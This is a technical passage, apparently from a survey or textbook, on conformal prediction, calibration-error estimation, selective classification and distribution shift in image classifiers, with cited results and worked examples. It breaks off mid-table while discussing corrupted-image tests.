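Nobody can guarantee per-input coverage, but users can look for signs of failure by measuring coverage separately for sets of each size. If per-input coverage held, every size would have 90% coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that a ResNet-152 with APS covered 88% of the photographs whose sets had at most one label and 97% of those whose sets had more than 100. A small penalty in RAPS brought these figures closer together. A large penalty made the sets smaller but shifted misses to hard photographs. With λ = 1, coverage was only 83% for sets of four to six labels.

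They also questioned whether per-input coverage is the right goal. To have exactly 90% coverage at every input, a perfect classifier would have to return the correct label 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

### Temperature scaling enlarges adaptive sets

Researchers often applied temperature scaling before computing prediction sets, assuming that better probabilities would give better sets. Dabah and Tirer tested this on six combinations of network and image dataset, with a 90% coverage target. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, where the best temperature was 1.52. The class gap is the average distance from 90% coverage, in percentage points, among the 5% of classes furthest from it.

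| Method | Set size before | Set size after | Class gap before | Class gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 1.62 | 1.57 | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| APS | 5.31 | 9.14 | 12.6 | 9.0 |
| RAPS | 2.88 | 4.96 | 11.7 | 7.9 |

Temperature scaling made coverage more even across classes for APS and RAPS but enlarged their prediction sets by more than 70%, while it hardly changed LAC. The pattern was the same on the other datasets, though the sets grew only slightly on CIFAR-10, where the networks were about 95% accurate.

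This is probably because a higher temperature moves softmax score from the top labels to the tail, which lowers the running totals that APS uses. In the five-label example, a temperature of 1.5 lowers the total at "dog" from 0.88 to 0.81. The threshold also falls, but it comes from calibration examples whose true labels rank low, where the total is already close to 1 and can't change much. More labels of a typical photograph then fit under the threshold.

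Temperature scaling therefore made the APS sets on ImageNet larger than they had to be. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied it before APS and got an average of 10.4 labels per set for a ResNet-152. Dabah and Tirer got 11.1 with scaling and 6.34 without it. The long tail is still a problem without scaling, since 6.34 is more than twice the fixed size of 2.63.

Since the temperature affects set size and class coverage in opposite directions, Dabah and Tirer suggest choosing it for the prediction sets rather than for calibration. A user who also wants calibrated probabilities can use one temperature for the reported confidence and another for the sets.

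LAC averaged 0.91 labels per set on CIFAR-10. A network that is right 95% of the time exceeds a 90% coverage target when every set holds one label, so LAC returns some empty sets to bring coverage closer to 90%. A stricter target is better for a classifier this accurate.

### Foundation models and scores beyond softmax

The networks in those experiments learned from one labelled dataset. Most image classifiers now start from a foundation model, a network trained on a very large and varied collection of images. Fillioux and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on top of each of eleven foundation models, including CLIP and several versions of DINOv2, and concluded that these models suit conformal prediction better than conventionally trained networks do.

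Their evidence for this is mixed. On ImageNet, APS sets averaged 9.5 labels for CLIP and 38.8 for a conventional network of the same design trained on ImageNet labels, even though the conventional network was more accurate (76% against 72%). With LAC, the conventional network had the smaller sets, averaging 2.4 labels against 3.0. CLIP's advantage with APS probably comes from a less noisy tail of class probabilities, which wouldn't benefit a user of LAC.

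More accurate models had smaller sets, but they didn't necessarily cover their weakest classes any better. In one ImageNet comparison of eight models, the largest DINOv2 model had the smallest sets with LAC, at 1.18 labels per set, but also the lowest worst-class coverage, at 24%. A single cut-off can reach 90% coverage overall even when a few classes have very low coverage, because it covers nearly all images in the many easy classes. Raising the temperature to 1.1 again enlarged the APS sets, from 9.5 labels to 11.1 for CLIP, and raised CLIP's worst-class coverage by less than one point.

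The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so (4, 2, 1) and (14, 12, 11) give identical scores. In *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) argue that the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards, carries information about how familiar an input is. They measure it with the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, which is 4.2 for the first list and 14.2 for the second. The negative of this number is called the "free energy", a term from physics. In their main example, a network gave two CIFAR-100 photographs almost the same top softmax score, 1.0 and 0.998. The first prediction was right, and the logarithm was 32.5. For the second photograph, the true label ranked 27th and the logarithm was 14.1.

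The method multiplies a score such as APS or RAPS by a smoothed version of this number. An input with twice the multiplier effectively gets half the threshold, so lists are shorter for familiar inputs and longer for unfamiliar ones. The coverage guarantee still holds because the new score is a fixed function of the input and the label.

On CIFAR-100 with a 90% target, the change made almost no difference, with RAPS sets staying at 3.13 labels. It helped at stricter targets, shrinking RAPS sets from 8.2 labels to 6.2 at 95% and from 30.9 to 23.6 at 99%. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the training loss unchanged, so ordinary training doesn't force the level of the logits to reflect familiarity. The level seems to reflect familiarity in these networks, but a user would have to check this for a new one.

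### Controlling a miss rate

Coverage counts each prediction as either a hit or a miss, which doesn't suit every task. A program that marks polyps in a photograph of the gut may find most of a polyp's pixels and miss the rest. The natural measure here is the miss rate, the share of polyp pixels left unmarked. Suppose the program marks every pixel with a score of at least 1 − λ. Raising λ marks more pixels, so the miss rate can only fall and false alarms can only rise. The user wants the smallest λ that keeps the miss rate below a target α.

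In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) extended split conformal prediction to losses of this kind. With n calibration images and a loss between 0 and 1, their rule is to choose the smallest λ for which

(total loss on the calibration images + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 1,000 calibration images and a target α of 10%, the average miss rate on those images must be at most 9.91%. This rule guarantees that the expected miss rate on a new image is at most α.

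1. Imagine that we also knew the true label of the new image. Let λ* be the smallest value that brings the average miss rate over all n + 1 images down to α.
2. The rule counts a loss of 1 for the new image, which is the worst possible. Any λ that satisfies the rule therefore also brings the true average down to α, so the chosen λ is at least λ*.
3. A larger λ never misses more, so the new image's miss rate at the chosen λ is no higher than at λ*.
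4. The value of λ* depends on the n + 1 images but not on their order. Since they are exchangeable, the new image is equally likely to be any of them, and its expected miss rate at λ* is their average, which is at most α.

When each loss is 0 or 1, the rule gives the same threshold as split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on polyp images, using 1,000 for calibration and 781 for testing, with a target miss rate of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits, the miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

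The loss matters as much as the guarantee, because a 10% miss rate could mean that the program misses the edges of every polyp, or that it finds nine of ten polyps completely and overlooks the other. For a physician who cares only about overlooked polyps, the loss should be 1 when the program marks none of the polyp and 0 otherwise.

Like coverage, this guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. Risk-controlling prediction sets, which Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2021, guarantee that the true miss rate is at most α for all but a share δ of calibration sets. The method computes an upper confidence bound on the miss rate for each λ, then chooses the smallest λ at which the bound is below α and stays below it for all larger values. The search needs no correction for trying many values. The true miss rate never rises with λ, so the method can fail only if the bound is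 below the true miss rate at the point where that rate crosses α, which has probability at most δ.

The two kinds of guarantee can lead to different thresholds. Suppose a screen is calibrated on 200 labelled hazardous items and should miss at most 5% of such items. Conformal Risk Control requires (misses + 1)/201 ≤ 0.05, which allows nine misses. If the scores have no ties, about 45% of calibration sets will produce a screen whose true miss rate is above 5%. A risk-controlling threshold with δ = 0.05 allows only four misses, because a screen with a true miss rate of 5% would miss four or fewer of 200 items 2.6% of the time. The stricter threshold will flag more harmless items, but it is probably the better choice for a safety screen, because the operator will calibrate once and then rely on the result for a long time.

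Both methods need a loss that never increases with λ, which rules out selective risk. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that without this property, the expected loss under their rule can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. They suggest replacing each loss with the largest value it takes at that λ or any higher one, but this gives useful thresholds only if the original loss was nearly monotone.

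Learn then Test, which Angelopoulos, Bates and others introduced in 2021, works for any bounded loss. It uses the calibration data to test, for each candidate threshold, the hypothesis that the true risk is above α, and it accepts only thresholds for which the test rejects that hypothesis. With m candidates, each test can use a significance level of δ/m. It is often better to fix an order in advance, test each candidate at the full level δ, and stop at the first failure. A threshold whose true risk is above α can then be accepted only if the first such threshold in the order is accepted, which has a probability of at most δ.

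Two papers look for weaker conditions under which the simpler rule still works. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that monotonicity controls the risk by making the choice of λ stable when one example is added to the data. Stability alone is enough, so other stable procedures can have guarantees too. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that the rule approximately controls the risk when there are many calibration examples relative to the number of candidate thresholds.

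### Errors among single-label sets

An easy way to abstain with prediction sets is to answer when the set has one label and send everything else to a person. Even if the sets have 90% coverage, these answers may be less than 90% accurate. Suppose 500 of 1,000 sets have one label. The sets miss the true label 100 times in total, and all 100 misses could be among those 500, for an error rate of 20%. In general, the error rate can be as high as α divided by the share of sets with one label, where α is the miss rate across all sets.

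The earlier table of ten photographs reaches this limit, with 90% coverage overall but one error among its six single labels. Real networks can also fall below 90% coverage on their smallest sets. In the ImageNet test of APS, 58% of the sets had at most one label, and 12% of those sets missed the true label. The limit on that miss rate is 17% when 58% of the sets are this small.

A classifier can have high coverage even when every single-label set it returns is wrong. *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (Habib and Shihab, 2026) gives an example with two labels, 0 and 1, where the true label is always 1. The classifier returns {0} for a random tenth of inputs and {0, 1} for the rest, so its coverage is exactly 90%.

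Networks that can stop after any of several layers to save computing time make the problem worse. If each of L layers has its own 90% sets and the network returns the first set with one label, the chance of missing the true label can be as high as L times 10%. In tests on eight combinations of language task and network, coverage fell to 81%. One repair gives each label the highest nonconformity score it has received at any layer so far and calibrates a single threshold on the scores at the last layer. A label that drops out can't return, so any set the network stops at contains the last layer's set, which has valid coverage. This restored coverage to 90%, but the network used 71% of its full running time instead of 51%.

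When a classifier can abstain, the solution is to calibrate on the same kind of inputs that it will answer. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (December 2025) describes a two-stage method for doing this. For example, the method could be applied with 99 calibration photographs, a desired answer rate of 70%, and a coverage target of 90% among the accepted photographs.

1. Rank the confidence scores of all 100 photographs, including the new one, and accept the top 70.
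2. If the new photograph is among them, so are 69 calibration photographs. Ignore the other 30.
3. Take the 63rd smallest nonconformity score of the 69, since 70 × 0.9 = 63, and use it as the threshold for the new photograph's prediction set.

The first step ranks the new photograph together with the calibration photographs to treat all 100 alike. If the user set the acceptance threshold on the calibration photographs alone, those photographs would have influenced the threshold and the new one would not, so the accepted photographs would no longer be exchangeable. The disadvantage is that the ranking changes with every new photograph. A user with plenty of data can avoid this by choosing the threshold on separate examples and keeping it fixed.

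The paper also gives a version that computes both thresholds once from the calibration data and adds safety margins, so that its guarantee holds for all but a share δ of calibration sets. On CIFAR-10, with a 70% answer rate, a 10% limit on misses and δ = 0.1, it reports a miss rate of 9.64% and an average of 2.4 labels per accepted set. These results look too good for the stated formula, whose margins should keep the miss rate on the 10,000 calibration photographs below about 7.9%. The figures fit a rule that allows for uncertainty in the answer rate but not in the misses, so the full guarantee would probably need larger label sets than the paper reports.

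Neither version guarantees anything about rejected inputs, which need some other form of review. Accepted inputs can still get several labels, and the average on CIFAR-10 was 2.4. Someone who needs a single label per answer can't enlarge the sets to lower a high error rate, and can only accept fewer inputs. They need to control the selective risk, which is what Geifman and El-Yaniv designed their 2017 threshold search to do.

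Learn then Test can do the same without dividing δ among the thresholds. The user starts with a strict acceptance threshold and lowers it in steps fixed in advance, stopping at the first threshold that fails. For a 5% error limit and δ = 0.05, the first threshold must accept at least 59 calibration examples, because fewer would not be enough evidence even with no errors. A threshold that accepts 200 examples passes only if at most four of them are errors.

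## What later tests changed, 2019 to 2026

Prediction sets and abstention both depend on the network's scores. Since 2017, researchers have retested the beliefs that modern networks are overconfident and that the largest softmax value is a good guide to when a classifier should abstain. The evidence for the first belief came mostly from ECE measurements, so they began by checking whether the ECE was reliable.

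### How binning distorts the calibration error

The ECE compares average confidence with accuracy inside each bin, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 holds 500 predictions scored at 0.91, of which 99% are right, and 500 scored at 0.99, of which 91% are right. Confidence and accuracy both average 0.95, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although every score is off by 0.08. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, warned that a lower ECE may therefore reflect more cancellation rather than better calibration.

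Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited data the binned error is never higher than the true one. It can be far lower. For any choice of bins, they could construct a case with a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49. They also looked for the effect in a real network, a VGG-16 whose ImageNet scores they had corrected with Platt scaling. With 15 bins, the calibration error was about 0.02. With more bins, it was at least twice as high. (They averaged the squared gaps and took the square root, which gives large gaps more weight than the ECE does.)

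Chance has the opposite effect and raises the ECE. If a perfectly calibrated classifier's scores are all close to 0.9, we expect 90 of the 100 predictions in a bin to be right, but 87 or 93 would not be surprising. The ECE counts the gap either way, so its average is above zero even though the true calibration error is zero. The table gives this classifier's average ECE when every bin holds the same number of predictions.

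| Test examples | 1 bin | 10 bins | 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 2.4% | 7.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

More bins reduce the cancellation but increase the noise, so some of the rise that Kumar, Liang and Ma saw with more bins may be due to chance.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the net effect by simulation. They fitted smooth curves to the published outputs of ten image networks and drew artificial test sets from the curves, so they knew the true calibration error. The usual ECE was sometimes too low and sometimes too high, and its bias was worst for perfectly calibrated classifiers. In a separate simulation, they needed more than 10,000 examples to detect a true error of 2%. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%.

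The bias also affects which correction a developer picks. Roelofs and colleagues used their fitted curves to determine whether histogram binning, isotonic regression or temperature scaling worked best for each of the ten networks. Choosing by ECE led to the best method for three networks, and choosing by a less biased estimate led to it for seven.

The main result from Guo and colleagues holds despite this criticism. With 10,000 test photographs and 15 bins, a calibrated classifier would have an average ECE of at most about 1.5% by chance, and their ResNet on CIFAR-100 had 16.5%. But the ECEs after correction, many of them near 1%, are too close to the noise to show that one good method beats another or that the corrected networks were fully calibrated.

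### Better estimates

The simplest improvement is to give each bin the same number of predictions. Most of a modern network's scores are near 1, so if the bins have equal width, the top bin holds nearly all the predictions and the others hold too few to measure accuracy well. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, using bins with equal counts reduced the bias of every binned estimate they tried.

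A second improvement comes from meteorology. It subtracts from each bin the squared gap that chance would produce:

corrected squared gap = (accuracy − confidence)² − accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (m − 1)

where m is the number of predictions in the bin. Suppose 86 of 100 predictions scored at 0.90 are right. The squared gap is 0.0016 and the correction is 0.0012, so three-quarters of the apparent error is what we would expect from luck. Kumar, Liang and Ma proved that the data needed for a good estimate grow with the number of bins if we leave out this correction, but only with its square root if we include it.

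Roelofs and colleagues proposed choosing the number of bins from the data. Their method assumes that a real classifier is right more often when it is more confident, so it adds bins one at a time until accuracy no longer rises from each bin to the next. This worked best for realistic, miscalibrated networks, while the meteorologists' correction worked better for networks that were already calibrated.

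Kumar, Liang and Ma also changed the classifier to make its calibration easier to measure. They fit a smooth curve to correct the scores, as in Platt scaling, then sort the corrected scores into bins and replace each score with its bin's average. The classifier outputs only a few distinct values, and a user can check each one. Histogram binning also outputs only a few values, but each is the share of right answers in a bin, which is noisier. If a bin holds 20 predictions with corrected scores between 0.84 and 0.88, the new method reports about 0.86, while histogram binning might report 0.75 or 0.95 by chance. With 1,000 calibration examples from CIFAR-10 and 100 bins per class, the new method had a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning. Both methods create ties between scores, which is a drawback for abstention.

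Other researchers have dropped bins altogether, partly because the exact calibration error can jump when the scores barely move. Suppose half of all inputs are positive and a classifier gives every input a 50% chance of being positive, which makes it perfectly calibrated. If it instead gives 50.1% to all the positives and 49.9% to all the negatives, its calibration error is about 0.5, because every input scored at 50.1% is positive. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) proposed adding a little random noise to the logits, which removes such jumps, but found that the ordinary binned ECE gave similar answers on pretrained image classifiers. *V-ECE* (2026) compares many newer estimators and estimates the right confidence for each prediction from all the other examples, so that the prediction's own label can't affect the value it is compared with. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows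 that when the gaps between confidence and accuracy are squared, the part of the binned error due to chance becomes negligible if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of examples. Overconfidence and underconfidence within the same bin can still cancel out.

None of these estimates shows whether a single class is badly calibrated. Nixon and colleagues computed the error separately for each class and then averaged. On ImageNet, histogram binning cut the ordinary ECE from 6.7% to 1.5%, but cut the class-by-class error only from 22.4% to 18.1%. Much of that 18.1% is probably noise, since ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class. Anyone checking the calibration of a rare class will face the same shortage of examples.

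### Newer networks are not always overconfident

The 2017 result still held for the networks of 2017 under the better estimates. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image classifiers to test whether it held for later networks. They found that the most recent were among the best calibrated, especially those that don't use convolutions (the small filters that older image networks slide across a picture). The best-known example is the Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words.

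Later tests had to allow for a bias in the expected calibration error (ECE) that varies with the classifier's accuracy. The number of right answers fluctuates less when 99% of predictions are right than when 70% are, so chance alone adds less to the ECE of a more accurate classifier.

Guo and colleagues had found that calibration worsened as a ResNet grew. Minderer and colleagues found that, within a family of networks, larger members were only slightly less well calibrated on ordinary test data. Calibration differed more between families, and neither network size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained those differences, so they concluded that architecture matters a great deal. They also found that when a classifier could abstain, the higher accuracy of large networks generally outweighed their poorer calibration.

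Some networks since then have been underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) compared newer networks (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with older ones (ResNet, ViT and Swin) on ImageNet. The newer ones made fewer errors, but their underconfidence gave them a higher ECE. The pattern held with 25 and 50 bins and with other measures of calibration. Convolutions can't be the whole explanation, since ConvNeXt has them and ViT doesn't. Training probably matters as well, because several popular techniques are designed to hold confidence down. The standard corrections worked well on the newer networks as long as the test data resembled the training data.

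A fixed threshold rejects correct answers when a model is underconfident and accepts wrong ones when it is overconfident. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested two models that answer questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the much smaller SmolVLM2-500M. On one dataset, the small model was right 92% of the time, but most of its scores lay between 0.37 and 0.63, for an ECE of 0.43. A threshold of 0.9 would have rejected nearly all of those correct answers. The larger model gave almost every answer a score of about 0.999. On the same dataset it was right 91% of the time, so its scores were only slightly too high. On a set of short visual questions, however, its ECE was 0.44, which means that over 40% of its answers were wrong. The same threshold would have accepted nearly all of them. Some of the miscalibration may come from the way the test combined word-by-word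 probabilities into one score. The two models also differ in size, design and numerical precision, and the comparison doesn't show which of these is responsible for the difference in calibration.

So modern networks aren't all overconfident. A developer has to measure each network's calibration, and should report whether its scores are too high or too low, which the ECE doesn't show.

### Training for calibration

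Temperature scaling corrects a network after training. Other methods work during training, when the log loss keeps rewarding higher confidence.

**Focal loss** reduces that reward. If p is the probability that the network gives to the true label, the loss is −(1 − p)^γ · ln(p), where the developer chooses γ. With γ = 2, an example with p = 0.5 has a loss of 0.17, compared with 0.69 for the log loss, and an example with p = 0.9 has a loss of 0.001, compared with 0.11. Raising p from 0.9 towards 1 therefore barely reduces the loss. Researchers designed focal loss in 2017 for finding objects in pictures, and Jishnu Mukhoti and colleagues applied it to calibration in 2020.

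Label smoothing replaces the training targets of 1 and 0 with less extreme values. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the true label and 0.01 for each of the others. Scores near 1 therefore increase the loss.

**Soft calibration objectives** add a calibration error to the loss. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the loss, but a small change in a score usually leaves it in the same bin, so the ordinary ECE can't guide how predictions are sorted into bins. *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, 2021) lets each prediction belong partly to several bins, in shares that change smoothly with the score. A score of 0.91 might count 55% towards a bin centred on 0.95 and 45% towards one centred on 0.85. The paper's other objective rewards a network for being certain when it is right and uncertain when it is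 wrong.

The table shows some of their results, in percent. They used equal-sized bins and squared gaps, so the figures aren't comparable with those of Guo and colleagues. "Penalty of 2018" is the penalty that Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues added to the log loss.

| Dataset | Training loss | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | log loss | 78.7 | 9.10 | 5.36 |
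| CIFAR-100 | focal | 78.3 | 4.66 | 6.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | focal + soft bins | 78.6 | 2.30 | 5.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | focal + soft certainty | 78.1 | 1.57 | 4.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | log loss | 95.5 | 5.59 | 1.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | log loss + penalty of 2018 | 95.0 | 1.55 | 1.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | focal + soft bins | 95.1 | 1.19 | 2.08 |
| ImageNet | log loss | 75.8 | 3.81 | 2.17 |
| ImageNet | log loss + soft certainty | 75.6 | 2.26 | 2.02 |

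Training for calibration helped a great deal on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet it did no better than ordinary training followed by temperature scaling, which is much less work. On CIFAR-10, the older penalty with temperature scaling did about as well as the best new objective.

Temperature scaling worsened calibration in all three networks trained with focal loss on CIFAR-100. The method uses the temperature with the lowest log loss, which may not give the lowest calibration error. Karandikar and colleagues got better results in most cases by choosing the temperature that minimised their soft-bin calibration error instead.

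### Summarising a risk–coverage curve

For abstention, how the scores rank the answers matters more than how well they are calibrated. To compare scores, researchers usually use the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all answer rates. For the ten photographs of cats, dogs and foxes, averaging the selective risk after each additional answer gives an AURC of 0.128, compared with 0.065 for the ideal ordering.

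*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that the AURC gives too much weight to errors with very high scores. The selective risk divides by the number of inputs answered, so an error on the highest-scoring input contributes 100% to the risk when the classifier answers one input, 50% when it answers two, and so on. With 10,000 inputs, that error adds about 14 times as much to the AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking.

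They propose dividing by the total number of inputs instead. The result is the share of all inputs that the classifier answers wrongly, and its average over all answer rates is the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve (AUGRC). The choice of denominator can change which classifier scores better, as shown below with two invented classifiers that each make three errors on ten inputs.

| Classifier | Ranks of the errors | AURC | AUGRC |
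|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 10 | 0.324 | 0.130 |
| B | 5, 6, 7 | 0.197 | 0.150 |

A lower area is better, so B scores better on the AURC and A scores better on the AUGRC. Classifier A makes fewer errors at every answer rate from 60% to 90%, and B makes fewer from 10% to 40%. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets and found that switching to the AUGRC substantially changed the ranking on five of the datasets.

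For a large test set, the AUGRC depends only on the accuracy a and on R, the probability that a correct prediction scores higher than a wrong one:

AUGRC = (1 − R) · a · (1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

The formula shows why R isn't enough by itself. A classifier with 50% accuracy and an R of 0.9 has an AUGRC of 0.150, while one with 90% accuracy and an R of 0.7 has an AUGRC of 0.032 because it makes far fewer errors.

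The AUGRC is the better summary for comparing methods in general. Someone who already knows the answer rate they will use should compare the errors at that rate, because the AUGRC and the AURC also average over rates they will never use. An error made with the highest confidence is worth examining whichever summary is used, because no practical threshold will exclude it.

### Softmax response is hard to beat

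*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2023) compared three kinds of methods for detecting a classifier's mistakes. Some estimate the network's uncertainty, some train a separate confidence score, and some test whether an input looks unlike the training data. Different groups of researchers had developed these methods and rarely compared them. The paper tested all three kinds on the same tasks, including tasks with shifted data. Softmax response, which uses the largest softmax value as the confidence score, did best overall. Newer methods beat it on some tasks, but none did so consistently.

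Not every network's softmax scores are good. Among the 523 ImageNet classifiers that Galil and colleagues tested, one ViT reached 99% accuracy on the 47% of photographs it was most confident about, and 95% accuracy on the top 80%. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv's ResNet had answered only 26% of the photographs at a 2% error limit. But EfficientNet-V2-XL, a competing network, could not reach even 95% accuracy, however few photographs it answered. Galil and colleagues also found that distillation, which trains a network to imitate another network's scores, consistently gave better confidence scores than the other training methods they compared.

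Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, trained networks with SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training, then ignored the selection head or abstention class and put a threshold on the ordinary class scores. The networks did as well or better this way than with their learned selectors at every answer rate. Earlier studies of the three methods had not made this comparison. Feng and colleagues concluded that the methods had beaten their predecessors because they trained better classifiers, and that the learned selectors had contributed little. The earlier comparison of Deep Gamblers with SelectiveNet on CIFAR-10 fits this explanation.

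*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 methods on 44 datasets of images and tables and found that no method was clearly best. The best choice depended on whether the user cared most about errors, hitting a target answer rate, or which classes the classifier rejected.

### Label smoothing and broken scores

Label smoothing improves the calibration of an overconfident network, but it can make abstention worse. Suppose a network gets eight of ten predictions right, with a score of 0.99 for each right answer and 0.95 for each wrong one. It is badly overconfident, but rejecting predictions that score below 0.97 removes every error. If smoothing changes the scores to 0.80 for the right answers and 0.82 for the wrong ones, the average confidence almost equals the accuracy, but raising the threshold now rejects the right answers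 before the wrong ones.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification and How to Fix It*, found that smoothing consistently harmed abstention on a range of large tasks. Their explanation comes from the training updates. Each update moves a label's logit in proportion to its target minus its current score. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1:

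1. If the network's top label is right, its target falls from 1 to 0.91, so each update raises the top logit by less than it otherwise would.
2. If the top label is wrong, its target rises from 0 to 0.01, so each update lowers the top logit by slightly less than it otherwise would.

Smoothing therefore lowers the top logit when the network is right and slightly raises it when the network is wrong, which narrows the difference that abstention relies on. Real networks don't fit the smoothed targets perfectly. If they did, a top label with true probability q would score 0.9q + 0.01, so every input would stay in the right order and smoothing would not harm abstention.

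The damage is often reversible. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2024) looked for better scores that a user could compute from the logits alone. They subtract the average logit, divide by the p-norm of the logits, and use the largest result as the confidence score. The p-norm is (Σ|zₖ|ᵖ)^(1/p), which for p = 2 is the ordinary vector length. The two sets of logits below already average zero.

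| Logits | Softmax response | Normalised score, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, −2, −2 | 0.995 | 0.82 |
| 8, 1, −9 | 0.999 | 0.66 |

The second input has the higher softmax score because its logits are larger overall. The first input's top label stands out more relative to the size of its logits. Dividing each input's logits by their overall size amounts to giving each input its own temperature, so it can reorder inputs far more than a single temperature can.

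Cattelan and Silva tested 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. Many had confidence scores that separated correct predictions from errors much less well than their accuracy would suggest, and normalisation fixed this. Once the scores were normalised, how well a classifier could abstain depended almost entirely on its accuracy. Xia and colleagues found that the same method recovered much of the abstention performance lost to label smoothing. The user needs labelled examples to choose p, and should keep the softmax score if normalisation doesn't improve on it. The normalised score isn't a probability, so Chow's rule doesn't apply to it directly, but a threshold search such as SGR still works.

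### Training a rejector or using a threshold

Rabanser and Papernot's 2025 study helps to show when a trained rejector could do better than a threshold. They bound the gap between a selective classifier and the ideal ordering by the sum of five terms:

- **Noise in the labels.** If each of 100 inputs has a true 90% chance of being classified correctly, nobody can know which ten will be wrong. The ideal ordering answers 90 of them without an error, while any real score has an expected error rate of 10%.
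- **Limits of the model.** The network may be unable to represent the true probabilities.
- **Ranking error.** The scores may put inputs in a different order from the one that the true probabilities would give.
- **Sampling noise.** The user sets the threshold with a limited number of examples.
- **Everything else**, including mistakes in implementation and changes in the data.

No confidence score can remove the first term, so part of the gap on any noisy task is permanent. A better score can reduce the ranking error. In the experiments, methods that used the network's internal features as well as its scores improved the ranking.

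A trained rejector is most useful when the model itself is too limited, as Corinna Cortes, Giulia DeSalvo and Mehryar Mohri argued in 2016. Suppose a program must separate sound parts from faulty ones with a single cut-off on a sensor reading. Parts that read below 5 are always sound, parts from 5 to 8 are always faulty, and parts above 8 are faulty half the time because the sensor fails there. The best cut-off is 5. If the program's confidence grows with distance from the cut-off, it is most confident above 8, where half its answers are wrong, and a confidence threshold will reject the reliable readings near 5 first. A separate rejector can learn to reject everything above 8. A deep network with enough data can learn to give those readings low confidence itself, so it needs a separate rejector less.

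For image classification, the evidence favours putting a threshold on the classifier's own scores over training a rejector, provided the developer checks that training hasn't damaged the scores' ranking. The training method still matters, because the methods designed to train a rejector produced better classifiers, but a developer can use those methods and then discard the rejector. The case for training a rejector is stronger when the classifier is simple, or when the task is to predict a number and there are no class scores to use.

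## What happens when the data change, 2019 to 2026

Developers choose temperatures and thresholds using a calibration set, so these values can be wrong when the data the classifier receives in use differ from that set. This difference is called distribution shift. Dust gathering on a camera lens, for example, could cause it.

A network sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal and gives its top label a score of either 0.95 or 0.60. When the top label scores 0.60, the second scores 0.20 and the other eight score 0.025 each. At the same score, the top label is wrong more often on blurry photographs than on sharp ones.

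| | Sharp | Blurry |
|---|---|---|
| Share scored at 0.95 | 75% | 50% |
| Right when scored at 0.95 | 98% | 77% |
| Right when scored at 0.60 | 66% | 48% |
| True label in the top two when scored at 0.60 | 86% | 68% |

The calibration set holds 800 sharp photographs and 200 blurry ones, and the network is perfectly calibrated on this mixture. The user abstains when the network's confidence is below 0.9. For prediction sets with 90% coverage, split conformal prediction keeps every label that scores at least 0.20, which gives one label for a confident prediction and two for a doubtful one. Then dust builds up until 80% of the photographs are blurry.

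| | Calibration data | Dusty lens |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a score of 0.95 | 95% | 83% |
| Accuracy at a score of 0.60 | 60% | 50% |
| ECE | 0% | 11% |
| Answer rate | 70% | 55% |
| Selective risk | 5% | 17% |
| Coverage | 90.5% | 77% |

All three methods fail, although the network and its thresholds are unchanged. Average confidence falls from 0.85 to 0.79, which is some warning, but accuracy falls much further, from 85% to 68%.

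### Temperature scaling and ensembles on corrupted images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured this effect on real networks. They trained ResNets on clean CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, then tested them on copies corrupted in 16 ways, such as by blurring, each at five intensities. They compared temperature scaling, fitted on clean photographs, with an ensemble that averages the scores of ten separately trained networks. The table gives the ECE in percent. A quarter of the corrupted test sets had an ECE above the upper quartile.

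| Dataset | ECE across corruptions | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | lower quartile | 5.7 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | median | 12.7 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
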